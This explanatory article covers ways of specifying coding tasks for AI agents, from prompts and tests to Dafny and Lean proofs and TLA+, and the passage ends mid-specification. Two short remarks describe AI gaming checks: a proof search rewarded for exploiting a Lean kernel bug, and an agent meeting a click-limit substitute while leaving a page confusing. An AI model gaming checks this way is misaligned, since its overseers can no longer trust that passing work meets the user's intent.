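# Specifying coding tasks for AI, from natural-language prompts to formal proof

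## What a specification is and the levels between a prompt and a proof

A program specification describes what a program should do, not how it does it. "Return the list in ascending order" is a specification, and quicksort is one of many programs that meet it. Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, by running the program, exploring its possible states, or writing a proof. Programmers have mostly worked without formal specifications, starting from a conversation, a ticket or a paragraph of documentation and settling the open questions while writing the code.

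AI coding agents, language-model systems that write, run and edit code with little supervision, now settle many of those questions instead. A developer can give an agent a task as one sentence, a set of tests, a type, a contract in logic or a theorem to prove. These forms differ in what they can express, how far a machine can check the result, and how much work the checking takes.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written specifications, defines the specification of a single function as a relation, the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable output for the input x. A program p meets the specification if (x, p(x)) belongs to the relation for every allowed input x. Methods of verification differ in how many inputs they cover. Proofs cover every allowed input, while tests cover a finite number chosen beforehand. Runtime checks cover the inputs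 that arrive in use, and catch an error only after it has happened.

The relation the user has in mind, though, is separate from the one somebody wrote down, and verification compares the program only with the written one. In *Intent Formalization*, a Microsoft Research article, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

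### Why the gap matters more with AI agents

The gap is as old as programming. Lahiri argues that AI widens it because agents produce code faster than people can review it, and because the code looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, which makes its errors harder to spot.

There is good, though narrow, evidence that people are reviewing code less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before they enter the shared code). In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored, and each reviewer handled twice as many as before. The share reviewed by any human fell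 from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The rate at which developers later reverted changes stayed flat, so there was no visible harm by that measure. But developers revert a change only when they notice a fault and choose to undo it, so the rate may miss programs that do something slightly different from what was intended.

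In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on public GitHub and found no recorded review on 61% of them. That figure alone overstates the contrast with human work. In the repositories where they could compare the two, 71% of agents' pull requests and 65% of people's got a review. By their counts, about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's had at least one human reviewer. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% on people's requests. A developer who reads a change in an editor and then merges it leaves no recorded review, so these data miss an unknown amount of reading.

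*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones and merged faster. But AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments in Duma and colleagues' full sample of agent pull requests, so comment counts are poor evidence of how much people read the code. People still look at a good deal of agent code, but often only lightly, and a light review is least likely to catch a clean program that solves the wrong problem.

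### One task at each level

Lahiri's example of such a program starts from a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. The task comes from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises for code-writing models. The intended reading is the second, but Lahiri notes that a typical model writes code for the first. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) had already used the task to show how an ordinary description can leave the intent open.

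Writing a specification in a formal language doesn't guarantee that it captures what the user meant. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a dataset that kept AI-generated programs only if a verifier could prove them against their specifications. The dataset still included a task to "remove duplicates" for which GPT-4 had formalised the wrong reading of the phrase.

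Suppose, then, that the developer wants [1,3,4], meaning every number that occurs exactly once, in its original order. The lowest level is the prompt, a single sentence. No tool can check code against it mechanically. A second model can review the code, but it has to interpret the same sentence.

A structured written specification is a longer document of requirements, edge cases and acceptance criteria that stays with the code. In this example, it might add that numbers occurring more than once are removed entirely, that the rest keep their order, and that an empty list gives an empty list. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit organise an agent's work around such documents. They can settle the ambiguity for a careful reader, but Lahiri objects that they remain informal, so a machine still has nothing definite to check the code against.

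Checking starts with the example test, one input with its expected output:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]
```

This line settles both the reading and the order, for one list. A program that returns [1,3,4] whatever the input passes it.

A property-based test replaces the single example with a general rule, and a library generates the inputs. Benjamin Livshits (2026), in Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, recommends the method because a developer and a model who forget the same edge case will write tests that miss it. With the Python library Hypothesis, one rule for the example is:

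```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 5)))
def test_only_unrepeated_numbers_survive(numbers):
    result = remove_duplicates(list(numbers))
    for x in result:
        assert numbers.count(x) == 1
```

The narrow range, 0 to 5, makes repeated numbers common. GPT-4 produced this same rule for Endres and colleagues as its formal version of the second reading. Every correct program satisfies the rule, but so does a program that always returns the empty list. A specification is weak if it accepts some wrong behaviour. GPT-4's rule for the first reading was also weak. It compared only the number of distinct values in the input and the output, so a program that returns the list unchanged would pass.

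Types specify what kind of value a function takes and returns, here a list of integers in both cases. A type checker analyzes the code without running it, and its result holds for every input. But a function that returns the list unchanged still passes. A refinement type narrows an ordinary type with a logical condition, such as "integer greater than zero". Here, it could require the output to be no longer than the input.

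A runtime contract is an executable precondition (what must hold of the input), postcondition (what must hold of the output) or invariant that the program checks each time it runs. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) traces the practice from "Design by Contract" and the language Eiffel to later notations such as JML, Spec# and Microsoft's Code Contracts. Lahiri's published postcondition for the second reading requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs once in the input is in the result.

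That seems to cover everything. Yet for [1,2,3,2,4] it also accepts [4,4,3,1], because neither clause limits repeats in the result or fixes the order. The single example test, supposedly a humbler form of specification, rejects that answer at once. A corrected contract needs a third clause:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    before = list(numbers)
    result = ...   # the program's own work goes here

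    # Lahiri's two clauses
    once = [n for n in before if before.count(n) == 1]
    assert all(n in once for n in result)
    assert all(n in result for n in once)

    # the missing clause: positions in the input must strictly increase
    places = [before.index(x) for x in result]
    assert all(a < b for a, b in zip(places, places[1:]))
    return result
```

The last check finds the position in the input of each number in the result. Counting from zero, [1,3,4] gives positions 0, 2 and 4, while [4,4,3,1] fails because its positions, 4, 4, 2 and 0, are out of order. The first line copies the input because Python functions can alter the list they receive. Without the copy, a program that emptied the list and returned an empty one would satisfy all three clauses.

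A method in Lahiri's 2024 paper might have exposed the gap. It changes a test's expected output and checks whether the postcondition still accepts it. For lists, however, the tool only dropped an element or inserted a random number. It would have found the gap if the random number happened to be another 1, 3 or 4.

A logical contract states the precondition and postcondition in logic, and a verifier proves them for all allowed inputs before the program runs. In Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in, the word `ensures` introduces a postcondition:

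```dafny
method RemoveDuplicates(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r <==> multiset(s)[x] == 1
  ensures forall i, j, p, q ::
    0 <= i < j < |r| && 0 <= p < |s| && 0 <= q < |s| &&
    s[p] == r[i] && s[q] == r[j] ==> p < q
```

The expression `multiset(s)[x]` counts how often x occurs in s, so the first clause combines Lahiri's two. The second requires any number that precedes another in the result to precede it in the input too. This also rules out repeats, since a number that occurs once in the input cannot precede itself. An SMT solver, a program that tries to decide logical formulas about numbers, arrays and other data, then looks for the proof. For code with a loop, the solver usually needs to be given a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass.

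Dependent types are types that can mention values. Livshits's illustration is matrix multiplication, where the type itself requires that the first matrix have as many columns as the second has rows. Proof assistants such as Lean build on types of this kind. In them the specification can be a theorem about the program, and a small kernel checks every step of its proof:

```lean
theorem removeDuplicates_spec (s : List Int) :
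    List.Sublist (removeDuplicates s) s ∧
    ∀ x, x ∈ removeDuplicates s ↔ s.count x = 1 := by
  sorry
```

`List.Sublist` means that you can get the result by deleting some elements of s without moving the others. This one condition covers both order and repeats. `sorry` marks a missing proof, so a developer can write the statement first and prove it later. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, uses `sorry` in the same way and counts any submitted proof that still contains it as a failure.

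Two kinds of specification fit this sequence badly. TLA+ describes a system as states and steps, and is used mainly for concurrent and distributed designs. It is little use for a function that takes one list and returns another, but would become useful if several processes edited the list at once. A domain-specific language belongs at the far end of the sequence, because a compiler generates the code from the specification. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of internet standards into 3D, a language for binary message formats. A verified toolchain turns the result into C or Rust parsers, and the system has produced them for 20 standard network formats. Nobody has to check the parser against the 3D description afterwards, but any mistake in the description is carried into the parser.

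### How rough the order is, and two accounts of it

The usual order mixes how much wrong behaviour a statement excludes with how many inputs the check covers. A plain type covers every input but excludes very little, while a test excludes every wrong answer on a single input. Neither the example test nor Lahiri's two-clause contract is stronger than the other. The program that always returns [1,3,4] passes the test but violates the contract on the input [5], and a program that answers the test with [4,4,3,1] fails it but satisfies the contract. Both quantities are separate from what a machine can decide at each level.

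Published versions of the spectrum differ partly because they serve different purposes. Lahiri has four levels: tests, code contracts, logical contracts and domain-specific languages. All four are formal, so the spectrum excludes prompts and structured documents, which people and models must translate into formal specifications. Lahiri treats the levels as complementary. Tests can check a postcondition before any program exists, and postconditions can guide the search for the invariants that a proof needs.

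Livshits goes from the prompt through unit tests, property-based tests, refinement types and dependent types to Lean. He leaves out runtime contracts and domain-specific languages, and gives the middle levels to types, which have no level of their own in Lahiri's scheme. A function that returns a matrix of zeros in the right shape has the right type, so Livshits's claim that dimension-checked matrices leave no under-specification at all is too strong.

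Lahiri and Livshits disagree mainly about the most formal level. Lahiri thinks missing specifications are the bottleneck, and that models can help write them while users confirm them. Livshits doubts that full specifications are worth having for most software, for two reasons. The first is what the essay calls "specification inversion", where proving a real application correct requires a flawless specification that is often longer and harder to write than the application. The second is the boundary problem, where a verified core still has to interact with databases, JSON parsing and caches that nobody has verified.

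Small programs do not show the inversion in length. In VERINA the median task has 9 lines of code and 4 of specification. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 competition problems in Rust, reports medians of 33 lines of code, 26 of specification and 94 of proof, so most of the length is proof. But these are self-contained puzzles whose authors stated exactly what they wanted. Livshits is writing about messy applications, which have no such description, and the benchmarks cannot settle whether the inversion occurs there. Both writers agree that a proof does not catch mistakes in the specification.

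### Specifications that are themselves wrong

The opposite of a weak specification is an over-strict one, which rejects some correct behaviour. If the developer had not cared about order, [4,3,1] would be a correct answer, but the example test would reject it. People usually notice this problem because a correct program fails a check and somebody investigates. Weakness is easier to miss because the incorrect program passes.

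Making a precondition stricter weakens a specification, the opposite of what happens with a postcondition. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible errors with a search for the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted array, where the answer is -1 if k is absent. A postcondition that accepts any position of k is weak, and one that doesn't allow -1 is over-strict. A precondition that requires a strictly increasing array makes the specification weak, because it excludes valid inputs such as [10,20,20,20,30], on which the program may then do anything. A precondition that checks only the array's length makes the specification over-strict, because it admits unsorted arrays, and a correct binary search would fail on these inputs it was never meant to handle.

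The weakest specification is a vacuous one, which every program satisfies. Its postcondition may always be true, as in `ensures true`, the example in Lahiri's 2024 paper, or its precondition may never be true. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the manual for a verifier of blockchain programs, contains a rule that assumes x is greater than 2 and less than 1 before it tests a function. No such x exists, so the rule passes whatever the function does. Certora's tool flags rules like this, and Dafny (2023) has an option that warns of proofs that rest on contradictory assumptions. Neither warning would help with [4,4,3,1], because a verifier cannot tell whether a missing clause was forgotten or never wanted.

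Research papers usually call these faults "unsound" and "incomplete", but which word refers to which fault varies between papers. The table gives the meaning of "sound" in four papers. "Complete" has the converse meaning in each.

| Source | A "sound" postcondition | A "sound" precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri | accepts every correct output | no separate definition |
| Xie and colleagues | accepts every correct output | admits no invalid input |
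| Agarwal and colleagues | accepts no wrong output | admits no invalid input |
| Ye and colleagues | accepts no wrong output | admits every valid input |

Both usages are reasonable. Ye and colleagues start from the set of programs that a specification allows, and Agarwal and colleagues start from the set of inputs and outputs. But VeriContest and Verus-SpecGym use "sound" differently even though both appeared in May 2026 and both concern specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. In VeriContest, a "sound" postcondition is one that is not over-strict, and in Verus-SpecGym it is one that is not weak.

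## What each level can express about a single program, and what a machine can decide

Suppose the developer has a specification for removing duplicates that is neither too weak nor too strict. No tool can take any program and always report correctly whether it meets that specification. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it.

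The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input, which no algorithm can decide in general. Take any program M and input i, and build this function:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    M(i)     # run M to the end and ignore the result
    return [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
```

The function is correct if M stops on i and never returns otherwise, so a tool that could judge the function would decide whether M halts on i. Some specifications only forbid wrong answers and allow a program to run forever. The same argument works for those if the function's last line returns a wrong answer, because the function then meets the specification exactly when M runs forever.

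Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that answers correctly for all programs, but it still allows a proof that one particular program is correct. A tool can also leave some programs undecided, accept only programs in a restricted form, or require a proof with each program and check it. Every formal level involves at least one of these compromises.

Faults are easier to confirm than correctness. If a program returns a wrong list for some input, and the postcondition is executable, a search through all inputs will eventually find that input, but no such search can confirm that a program is correct.

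### Fixed tests and random tests

For any finite set of tests, infinitely many wrong programs pass. Changing a correct program's answer for one list that no test uses makes the program wrong, but it still passes every test. There are infinitely many such lists, and each gives a different wrong program.

The argument fails if the function has few possible inputs. A function that takes two true-or-false values has only four, so testing all four proves it correct, provided that it always gives the same answer to the same input. The argument also fails if something else restricts the program. For example, two tests are enough for a function that has to be linear, because two points determine a straight line, but nothing restricts an agent's code in this way.

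A machine can decide whether a test passes once the program stops. For programs that don't stop, test runners use a time limit, which cannot distinguish an endless loop from a slow program. A person or a model has to supply the expected output for every input.

Property-based tests need a rule instead of expected outputs, and they let the tester put a number on the remaining doubt. Suppose that the program breaks the rule on a fraction p of the inputs that the generator produces, and that the generator draws each input independently. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To push this below 5% for p = 0.001, the tester needs

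n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

which means 2,995 passes in a row. For small p the answer is close to 3/p, so a fault rate of one in a million takes about three million passes. The result doesn't mean that the program is correct with 95% probability. It means that a program with a fault rate of 0.001 or more would get through 2,995 tests less than 5% of the time.

Random testing is impractical for finding very rare faults. If a function of one 64-bit integer fails on a single value, then p is 2^−64, and a billion uniformly random tests a second would take over 580 years on average to find that value. Testers find such faults by other means, such as reading the code or choosing inputs that reach a particular branch.

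The fraction p also depends on the generator, not on the lists users will eventually pass in. If a generator fills lists of ten with uniformly random 64-bit integers, the chance that any two of the ten match is about 45 in 2^64. A program that returns its input unchanged is wrong on every list with a repeat, yet on average it would pass about 4 × 10^17 of these tests before failing one. Drawing the numbers from 0 to 5, as the earlier Hypothesis test did, makes repeats common, but it never tests negative numbers, so a program that mishandles them passes. Somebody therefore has to choose the generator as carefully as the rule.

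### Runtime contracts

A runtime contract applies an executable rule to the inputs a program actually receives, so nobody has to guess which inputs a generator should produce. The contract can only express what a program can compute about the current run.

Some conditions have no executable form. The natural postcondition for a compiler is that the program it produces behaves like the source program on every input, and by Rice's theorem no runtime check can decide that in general. Other conditions are executable but slow. The contract for `remove_duplicates` rescans the whole list to count the occurrences of each element, which takes about 100 million comparisons for 10,000 numbers. A program that uses a hash table removes the duplicates in time roughly proportional to the length of the list. Developers often turn such checks off in production, and then the contract covers only the runs in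 testing.

In 2000, Fred Schneider described a more general limit in work on security policies. A monitor that can only watch one execution and stop it can enforce only safety properties. A program violates a safety property at a definite point, and nothing it does later can repair the violation. "The program never returns a repeated number" is a safety property, but "the program eventually returns" is not, because however long the monitor has waited, the program might still return. A time limit enforces a stricter property instead, that the program returns within, say, one second.

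### Types and refinement types

Type checkers avoid Rice's theorem by rejecting some correct programs. Mario Carneiro, a researcher on the theory of Lean, gives an example in reply to Vergo's question *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?* (2025). The expression `if true then "hi" else 1` always produces a string, but an ordinary type checker does not accept it as a string, because it ignores the condition and one branch is a number. Carneiro argues that any decidable type system has to reject some correct programs, and that simple rules also let programmers predict what the checker will accept.

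Refinement types let the programmer say more by adding conditions on values. The most common design, liquid types, restricts the conditions to logics that an SMT solver can decide. Suppose that a recursive version of `remove_duplicates` has a result type requiring the output v to be no longer than the input s. The function handles the tail t of the list first, then either returns that result or puts one more number in front of it. The second case reduces to this implication:

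len(t) = len(s) − 1 and len(v) ≤ len(t) together imply len(v) + 1 ≤ len(s)

This is linear integer arithmetic, which allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. An algorithm can decide every statement of this kind, so the programmer writes the type but no proof. Fonseca (2026), in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, calls liquid types a personal "sweet spot" for this reason. Fonseca's example is a rule that no code may call `read()` on a file after `close()`.

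The restriction excludes multiplication of two unknown integers and, in general, free use of "for all" and "there exists", because these take arithmetic outside the decidable part. In the running example, the length condition fits easily, and so does the condition that every number in the output occurs in the input, if the solver handles sets. "Occurs exactly once" is harder, because counting is a recursive function over a list of unknown length. A solver that has no definition of `count` can use only the fact that equal lists have equal counts. The programmer must then supply further facts about counting, and the method begins to resemble ordinary proof. Fonseca notes that LiquidHaskell, a refinement-type checker for Haskell, can reach the expressive power of Lean if people write proofs in it, so the boundary depends on how people usually use the tools.

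Even in a decidable logic, the checker can reject a correct program, because the programmer's types may be true but leave out something the next step needs. Someone then has to strengthen a type or rewrite the code.

### Logical contracts and loop invariants

Logical contracts drop the restriction to decidable logics. They rest on Hoare logic, whose history Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace from Alan Turing's 1949 proposal that programmers attach separately checkable assertions to their code. In 1969 Tony Hoare turned the idea into a set of rules about program text. The basic statement is the Hoare triple

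{P} S {Q}

which means that if P holds before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards.

The rule for assignment works backwards: if x ≤ 10 must hold after `x := x + 1`, the rule replaces x with x + 1 in that condition, so x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold before it. Repeating this step from the last line to the first gives the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees the postcondition. For code without loops, the calculation is mechanical and produces a formula that contains no program code.

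Loops stop the calculation, because nobody knows in advance how many times to repeat it. Hoare's rule asks for a loop invariant I instead. If one pass through the body S preserves I whenever the loop condition B holds, then

{I} while B do S {I and not B}

In Dafny, a loop that meets the first clause of the contract for the running example looks like this:

```dafny
method RemoveDuplicates(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
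  ensures forall x :: x in r <==> multiset(s)[x] == 1
{
  r := [];
  var k := 0;
  while k < |s|
    invariant 0 <= k <= |s|
    invariant forall x ::
      x in r <==> (x in s[..k] && multiset(s)[x] == 1)
  {
    assert s[..k+1] == s[..k] + [s[k]];
    if multiset(s)[s[k]] == 1 {
      r := r + [s[k]];
    }
    k := k + 1;
  }
  assert s[..k] == s;
}
```

Here `s[..k]` means the first k elements of s. The main invariant is that, of the numbers the loop has already reached, r holds exactly those that occur once in the whole list. On [1,2,3,2,4], r goes from [] to [1], then [1,3], then [1,3,4], and neither 2 changes it.

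The verifier has to prove that the invariants hold before the loop, when r and `s[..0]` are both empty. It also has to prove that each pass through the loop preserves them. If `s[k]` occurs once, the invariants for r and k must imply the same invariants for r + [s[k]] and k + 1. Otherwise, they must imply the invariants for r and k + 1. Finally, the invariants must imply the postcondition when the loop ends. At that point k is at least |s| and, by the first invariant, at most |s|, so `s[..k]` is the whole list.

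An invariant can be true but too weak to prove the postcondition. "Every number in r occurs once in s" holds throughout this loop, but it would also hold if the loop added nothing to r. Proving the order clause from the full contract requires a further invariant and the seemingly obvious fact that a number which occurs once in the list has only one position there. A solver may fail to derive this fact from Dafny's definition of `multiset`. The programmer can then state it as a lemma, a separate small theorem, and prove it.

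Hoare's original rules cover only runs that finish. One of the first programs Hoare proved correct divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y. Its triple is true even though, as Apt and Olderog point out, the program runs forever when y is 0. To prove that a loop stops, the programmer also needs a quantity that decreases on each pass and cannot go below zero. In the Dafny loop this is |s| − k, which Dafny can infer automatically.

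For a correct program, suitable invariants exist under fairly mild conditions. Apt and Olderog present the result, which Stephen Cook published in 1978. Cook proved that Hoare's rules are enough to prove every true triple about programs built from assignments, conditionals and while loops, given two things. The assertion language must be able to describe the set of states that a program can reach, and the person doing the proof must be able to look up whether any assertion is true. This is called relative completeness. (It is a property of the proof rules, and unrelated to the "complete" specifications in the research papers.)

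The second condition can't be met in practice, because no proof system for ordinary arithmetic can derive all the true statements and no false ones. The proof of Cook's theorem is also little help in finding invariants. One version uses the loop's weakest precondition as the invariant, without the guarantee that the loop stops, which amounts to saying "if the loop finishes from here, the answer will be right". This invariant is correct but restates the problem.

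Verifying a program like the one above produces formulas that mix quantifiers, arithmetic and sequences, and no algorithm can decide all formulas of that kind. An SMT solver tries to prove a formula by showing that nothing can satisfy its negation. When the formula contains "for all x", the solver has to pick particular values of x to try, usually by matching patterns against expressions already in the problem. If it runs out of matches or time, it returns "unknown". The `assert` lines in the Dafny code give the solver useful expressions to match, without adding anything to the specification.

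A proof can therefore fail because the program or the contract is wrong, an invariant is too weak or a hint is missing. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records each attempt by the Verus verifier as proved, rejected or, in cases such as a timeout, unresolved. It treats only a proved result as conclusive, since a rejected attempt doesn't show that the statement is false.

### Dependent types and the limits of proof checking

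Proof assistants with dependent types treat a proposition as a type and a proof as a value of that type. In Lean, as *Notes on Lean* explains, `0 = 0` is a type, and the built-in value `rfl` belongs to it. To disprove a proposition, one writes a function that turns any proof of it into a value of the type `False`, which has no values, as *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) describes. A program and a theorem about it are then expressions in the same language:

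```lean
def removeDuplicates (s : List Int) : List Int :=
  s.filter (fun x => s.count x == 1)

example : removeDuplicates [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] = [1, 3, 4] := rfl
```

The last line is the example test restated as a theorem. Lean checks it by computing both sides and comparing the results. For the general theorem, about all lists, the person or model has to supply a proof. Only the logic limits what the developer can state. "This function sorts", "this compiler preserves meaning" and "this cipher decrypts what it encrypts" are all ordinary types.

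Finding a proof is undecidable in a logic this strong. Checking one is much closer to mechanical, but type checking is not always decidable. Lennon Bertrand and Krishnaswami (2023) cite Gilles Dowek's result that type checking for dependent types is undecidable in general. Rocq and Lean address this by requiring annotations, such as the type of a function's argument. Decidability also depends on the rule for equality. Type checking is decidable in intensional type theory but undecidable in extensional type theory (nLab, *type checking*). In extensional type theory, two expressions are interchangeable whenever they can be proved equal, so the checker might have to find that proof. In intensional type theory, which Rocq and Lean both follow, the checker only has to determine whether the expressions are equal by computation.

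Checking is decidable in theory for Rocq in its ordinary configuration. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) lists a correct and complete type checker for the system's core language among the project's results. The guarantee that checking always stops depends on normalisation, which means every computation inside a well-typed expression ends. *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues, 2026) explains that Rocq cannot prove this about its own logic. Normalisation would imply that the logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The guarantee also depends on the settings, because Rocq loses normalisation if the user turns on an optional rule about equality proofs, according to *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025).

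Lean's theory is undecidable even with full annotations. Broekhoff works through the construction from Carneiro's 2019 thesis, which starts from the false assumption that no sequence of natural numbers can increase forever from 0. Under this assumption, Lean's rules permit a recursive function that moves from n to n + 1 while a chosen machine has not halted after n steps, and returns a fixed value once it has. By Lean's rules for computation, the function applied to 0 equals the fixed value exactly when the machine halts. A checker that recognised every equality in the theory would therefore solve the halting problem. The construction relies on proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal, which lets the function keep unfolding even though the assumption has no real proof.

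Lean's actual checker uses a weaker test that doesn't recognise every such equality. It can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c, so Lean rejects some valid proofs. Users seldom meet them, and can usually get past one by adding an intermediate step. Carneiro says in reply to Vergo that Lean's checking is undecidable "for the 'wrong' reasons", and the halting of ordinary programs isn't one of them. If Lean can't establish that a recursive function stops, it rejects the definition until the user supplies a proof that it does, which Lean then only has to check.

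Some Lean expressions can send the equality check into an endless loop. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) gives an example and presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean itself. To handle such loops, this checker stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls among its main functions. That limit was high enough for it to check all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, though it ran 20% to 50% slower than the original checker.

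A decidable check can also be very slow. *Quadratic type checking for objective type theory* (2021) includes the theorem that equality in the typed lambda calculus, the small language at the core of these systems, is not elementary recursive, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the worst-case running time. A very short proof can require the checker to run an enormous computation. People writing proofs avoid such cases because they want checking to finish in a reasonable time, and Carneiro designed Lean4Lean for real projects, not hostile input.

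### Why finding a proof is so much harder than checking it

Finding a proof is much harder for a machine than checking one. The time needed to check a proof depends on the proof. To find one from the statement alone, a machine can try every possible text in order of length. This search ends if a proof exists and otherwise runs forever.

In a logic strong enough for arithmetic, no computable formula can take the length of a provable statement and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a search that reached the limit without finding a proof would show that there was none. That would decide which statements are provable, which is impossible in such a logic. In linear integer arithmetic, by contrast, the solver can always finish. Greater expressiveness adds far more difficulty to finding proofs than to checking them, although a theorem whose only proofs are very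 long also takes a long time to check.

This is why it matters less who or what finds the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that users can ignore bugs in the search, because a relatively small kernel checks the result. Lean's reference manual adds that the finished proof contains enough evidence for other programs to check it independently. A language model that is wrong nine times out of ten is a poor judge of whether code is correct, but it can be a good source of proofs, since a wrong attempt wastes only the time and money spent on it.

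The older case for refinement types was that finding proofs was hard, so it was worth giving up some expressiveness to have a solver find them. Fonseca now doubts that tradeoff, writing that very few people had the skill and time to verify a large project in full until a few months earlier, but that frontier models have since become "superhuman" at generating proofs. Fonseca also warns that cheap, subsidised tokens are part of the reason and that cheaper methods may matter again if prices rise, and asks for faster type checking in Lean, since the checker still has to process each of a model's failed attempts.

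The theory supports Fonseca on the direction of the change. The size of the change depends on how often models find the proofs, which can be measured only on benchmarks and real projects.

All of this depends on the kernel being correct. While trying to prove part of Lean4Lean correct, Carneiro found a bug in Lean's own kernel. Lean stored a measure of how deeply variables were nested in a field of limited size. An expression with about 16 million nested layers overflowed the field, and the kernel then treated an expression that contained a variable as if it had none. A user could have exploited this to derive a contradiction, and from that prove anything. Lean's developers fixed the bug after it was reported. An ordinary proof seems very unlikely to reach that depth, but an automated search rewarded for any accepted proof would also be rewarded for exploiting such a bug.

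### Properties that compare runs

A contract in the usual form describes one run at a time, and some requirements, such as keeping a key secret, cannot take that form. Suppose the contract requires each surviving number exactly once, in any order, and the program can read a secret key. The program could return [1,3,4] when the first bit of the key is 0 and [4,3,1] when it is 1. Every run would meet the contract while revealing a bit of the key. Ten surviving numbers have 3,628,800 possible orders, enough to encode 21 bits.

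The missing requirement is that two runs with the same list and different keys return the same result. No single run can violate it, so a runtime contract that checks one run cannot detect a violation, and Schneider's monitor cannot enforce it exactly. The monitor could enforce the stricter safety property that the program never reads the key, but this would also stop programs that need the key for a legitimate purpose.

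Researchers call a requirement k-safety if k runs are enough to show a violation. Secrecy of this kind needs two runs. A comparison function for sorting needs three, because it may wrongly put a before b, b before c, and c before a. Property-based tests can check such requirements by calling the function several times within one test. For example, a test for the original version of the task can reverse the input and check that the output is reversed too.

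A verifier can prove a requirement about two runs by treating two copies of the program as one larger program and putting an ordinary contract on the pair. Relational Hoare logics provide rules for this. *Alignment complete relational Hoare logics for some and all* (2023) studies how to line up the steps of the two copies, which affects how hard the proof is. If one copy finishes before the other starts, the invariants must describe everything the first loop computed, but if the loops advance together, the invariants may only need to state that the two results so far are equal. The paper also covers requirements of the form "for every run of this program there is some run of that one", which come up when a program can make arbitrary choices.

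In Lean, secrecy for a function f of a list and a key is an ordinary theorem, `∀ s k₁ k₂, f s k₁ = f s k₂`, but it covers only what f returns. If the program takes longer for some keys than for others, an attacker who times it can still learn something about the key. To rule this out, the developer would have to add time to the model, and actual timing depends on caches and processors that few models describe fully. Whether a program meets a limit on average response time depends on the whole collection of runs, and if a single run can take arbitrarily long, no fixed number of runs is enough to show a violation.

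Some requests, such as "make the settings page less confusing" or "keep the code easy to change", have no agreed relation between inputs and outputs to write down. A developer can formalise a substitute, such as a limit on the number of clicks or the length of a function, but an agent can meet the click limit and leave the page just as confusing.

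## Specifying concurrent systems in TLA+

A call to `remove_duplicates` runs alone, so its contract only has to relate its input to its output. When several programs share data, many faults come from the order in which they act, and the system can fail even if every function meets its contract.

Suppose a shop has one item left, and two workers, A and B, handle two orders at once by running the same function:

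```python
def sell():
    global stock
    if stock >= 1:           # check
        stock = stock - 1    # subtract
```

Hoare's rules let us prove that if stock is at least 0 before `sell`, it is at least 0 afterwards. If the check passes, stock is at least 1, so subtracting 1 leaves at least 0. But the proof assumes that nothing else changes stock between the check and the subtraction. If two workers run `sell` when one item is left, their two checks and two subtractions can happen in six orders. In two of them, one worker finishes before the other starts, so the second finds no stock and subtracts nothing. In the other four, both workers check before either subtracts, so both see one item and stock ends at -1.

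Ordinary tests will rarely trigger those four orders, because the gap between the two lines may last less than a microsecond. Some verifiers let a developer state in each contract what other threads may do in the meantime. Leslie Lamport's language TLA+ instead describes the whole system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them.

### The parts of a specification

```tla
EXTENDS Integers
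CONSTANT Workers
VARIABLES stock, pc
vars == <<stock, pc>>

Init == /\ stock = 1
        /\ pc = [w \in Workers |-> "check"]

Check(w) == /\ pc[w] = "check"
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![w] =
                        IF stock >= 1 THEN "take" ELSE "done"]
            /\ stock' = stock

Take(w) == /\ pc[w] = "take"
           /\ stock' = stock - 1
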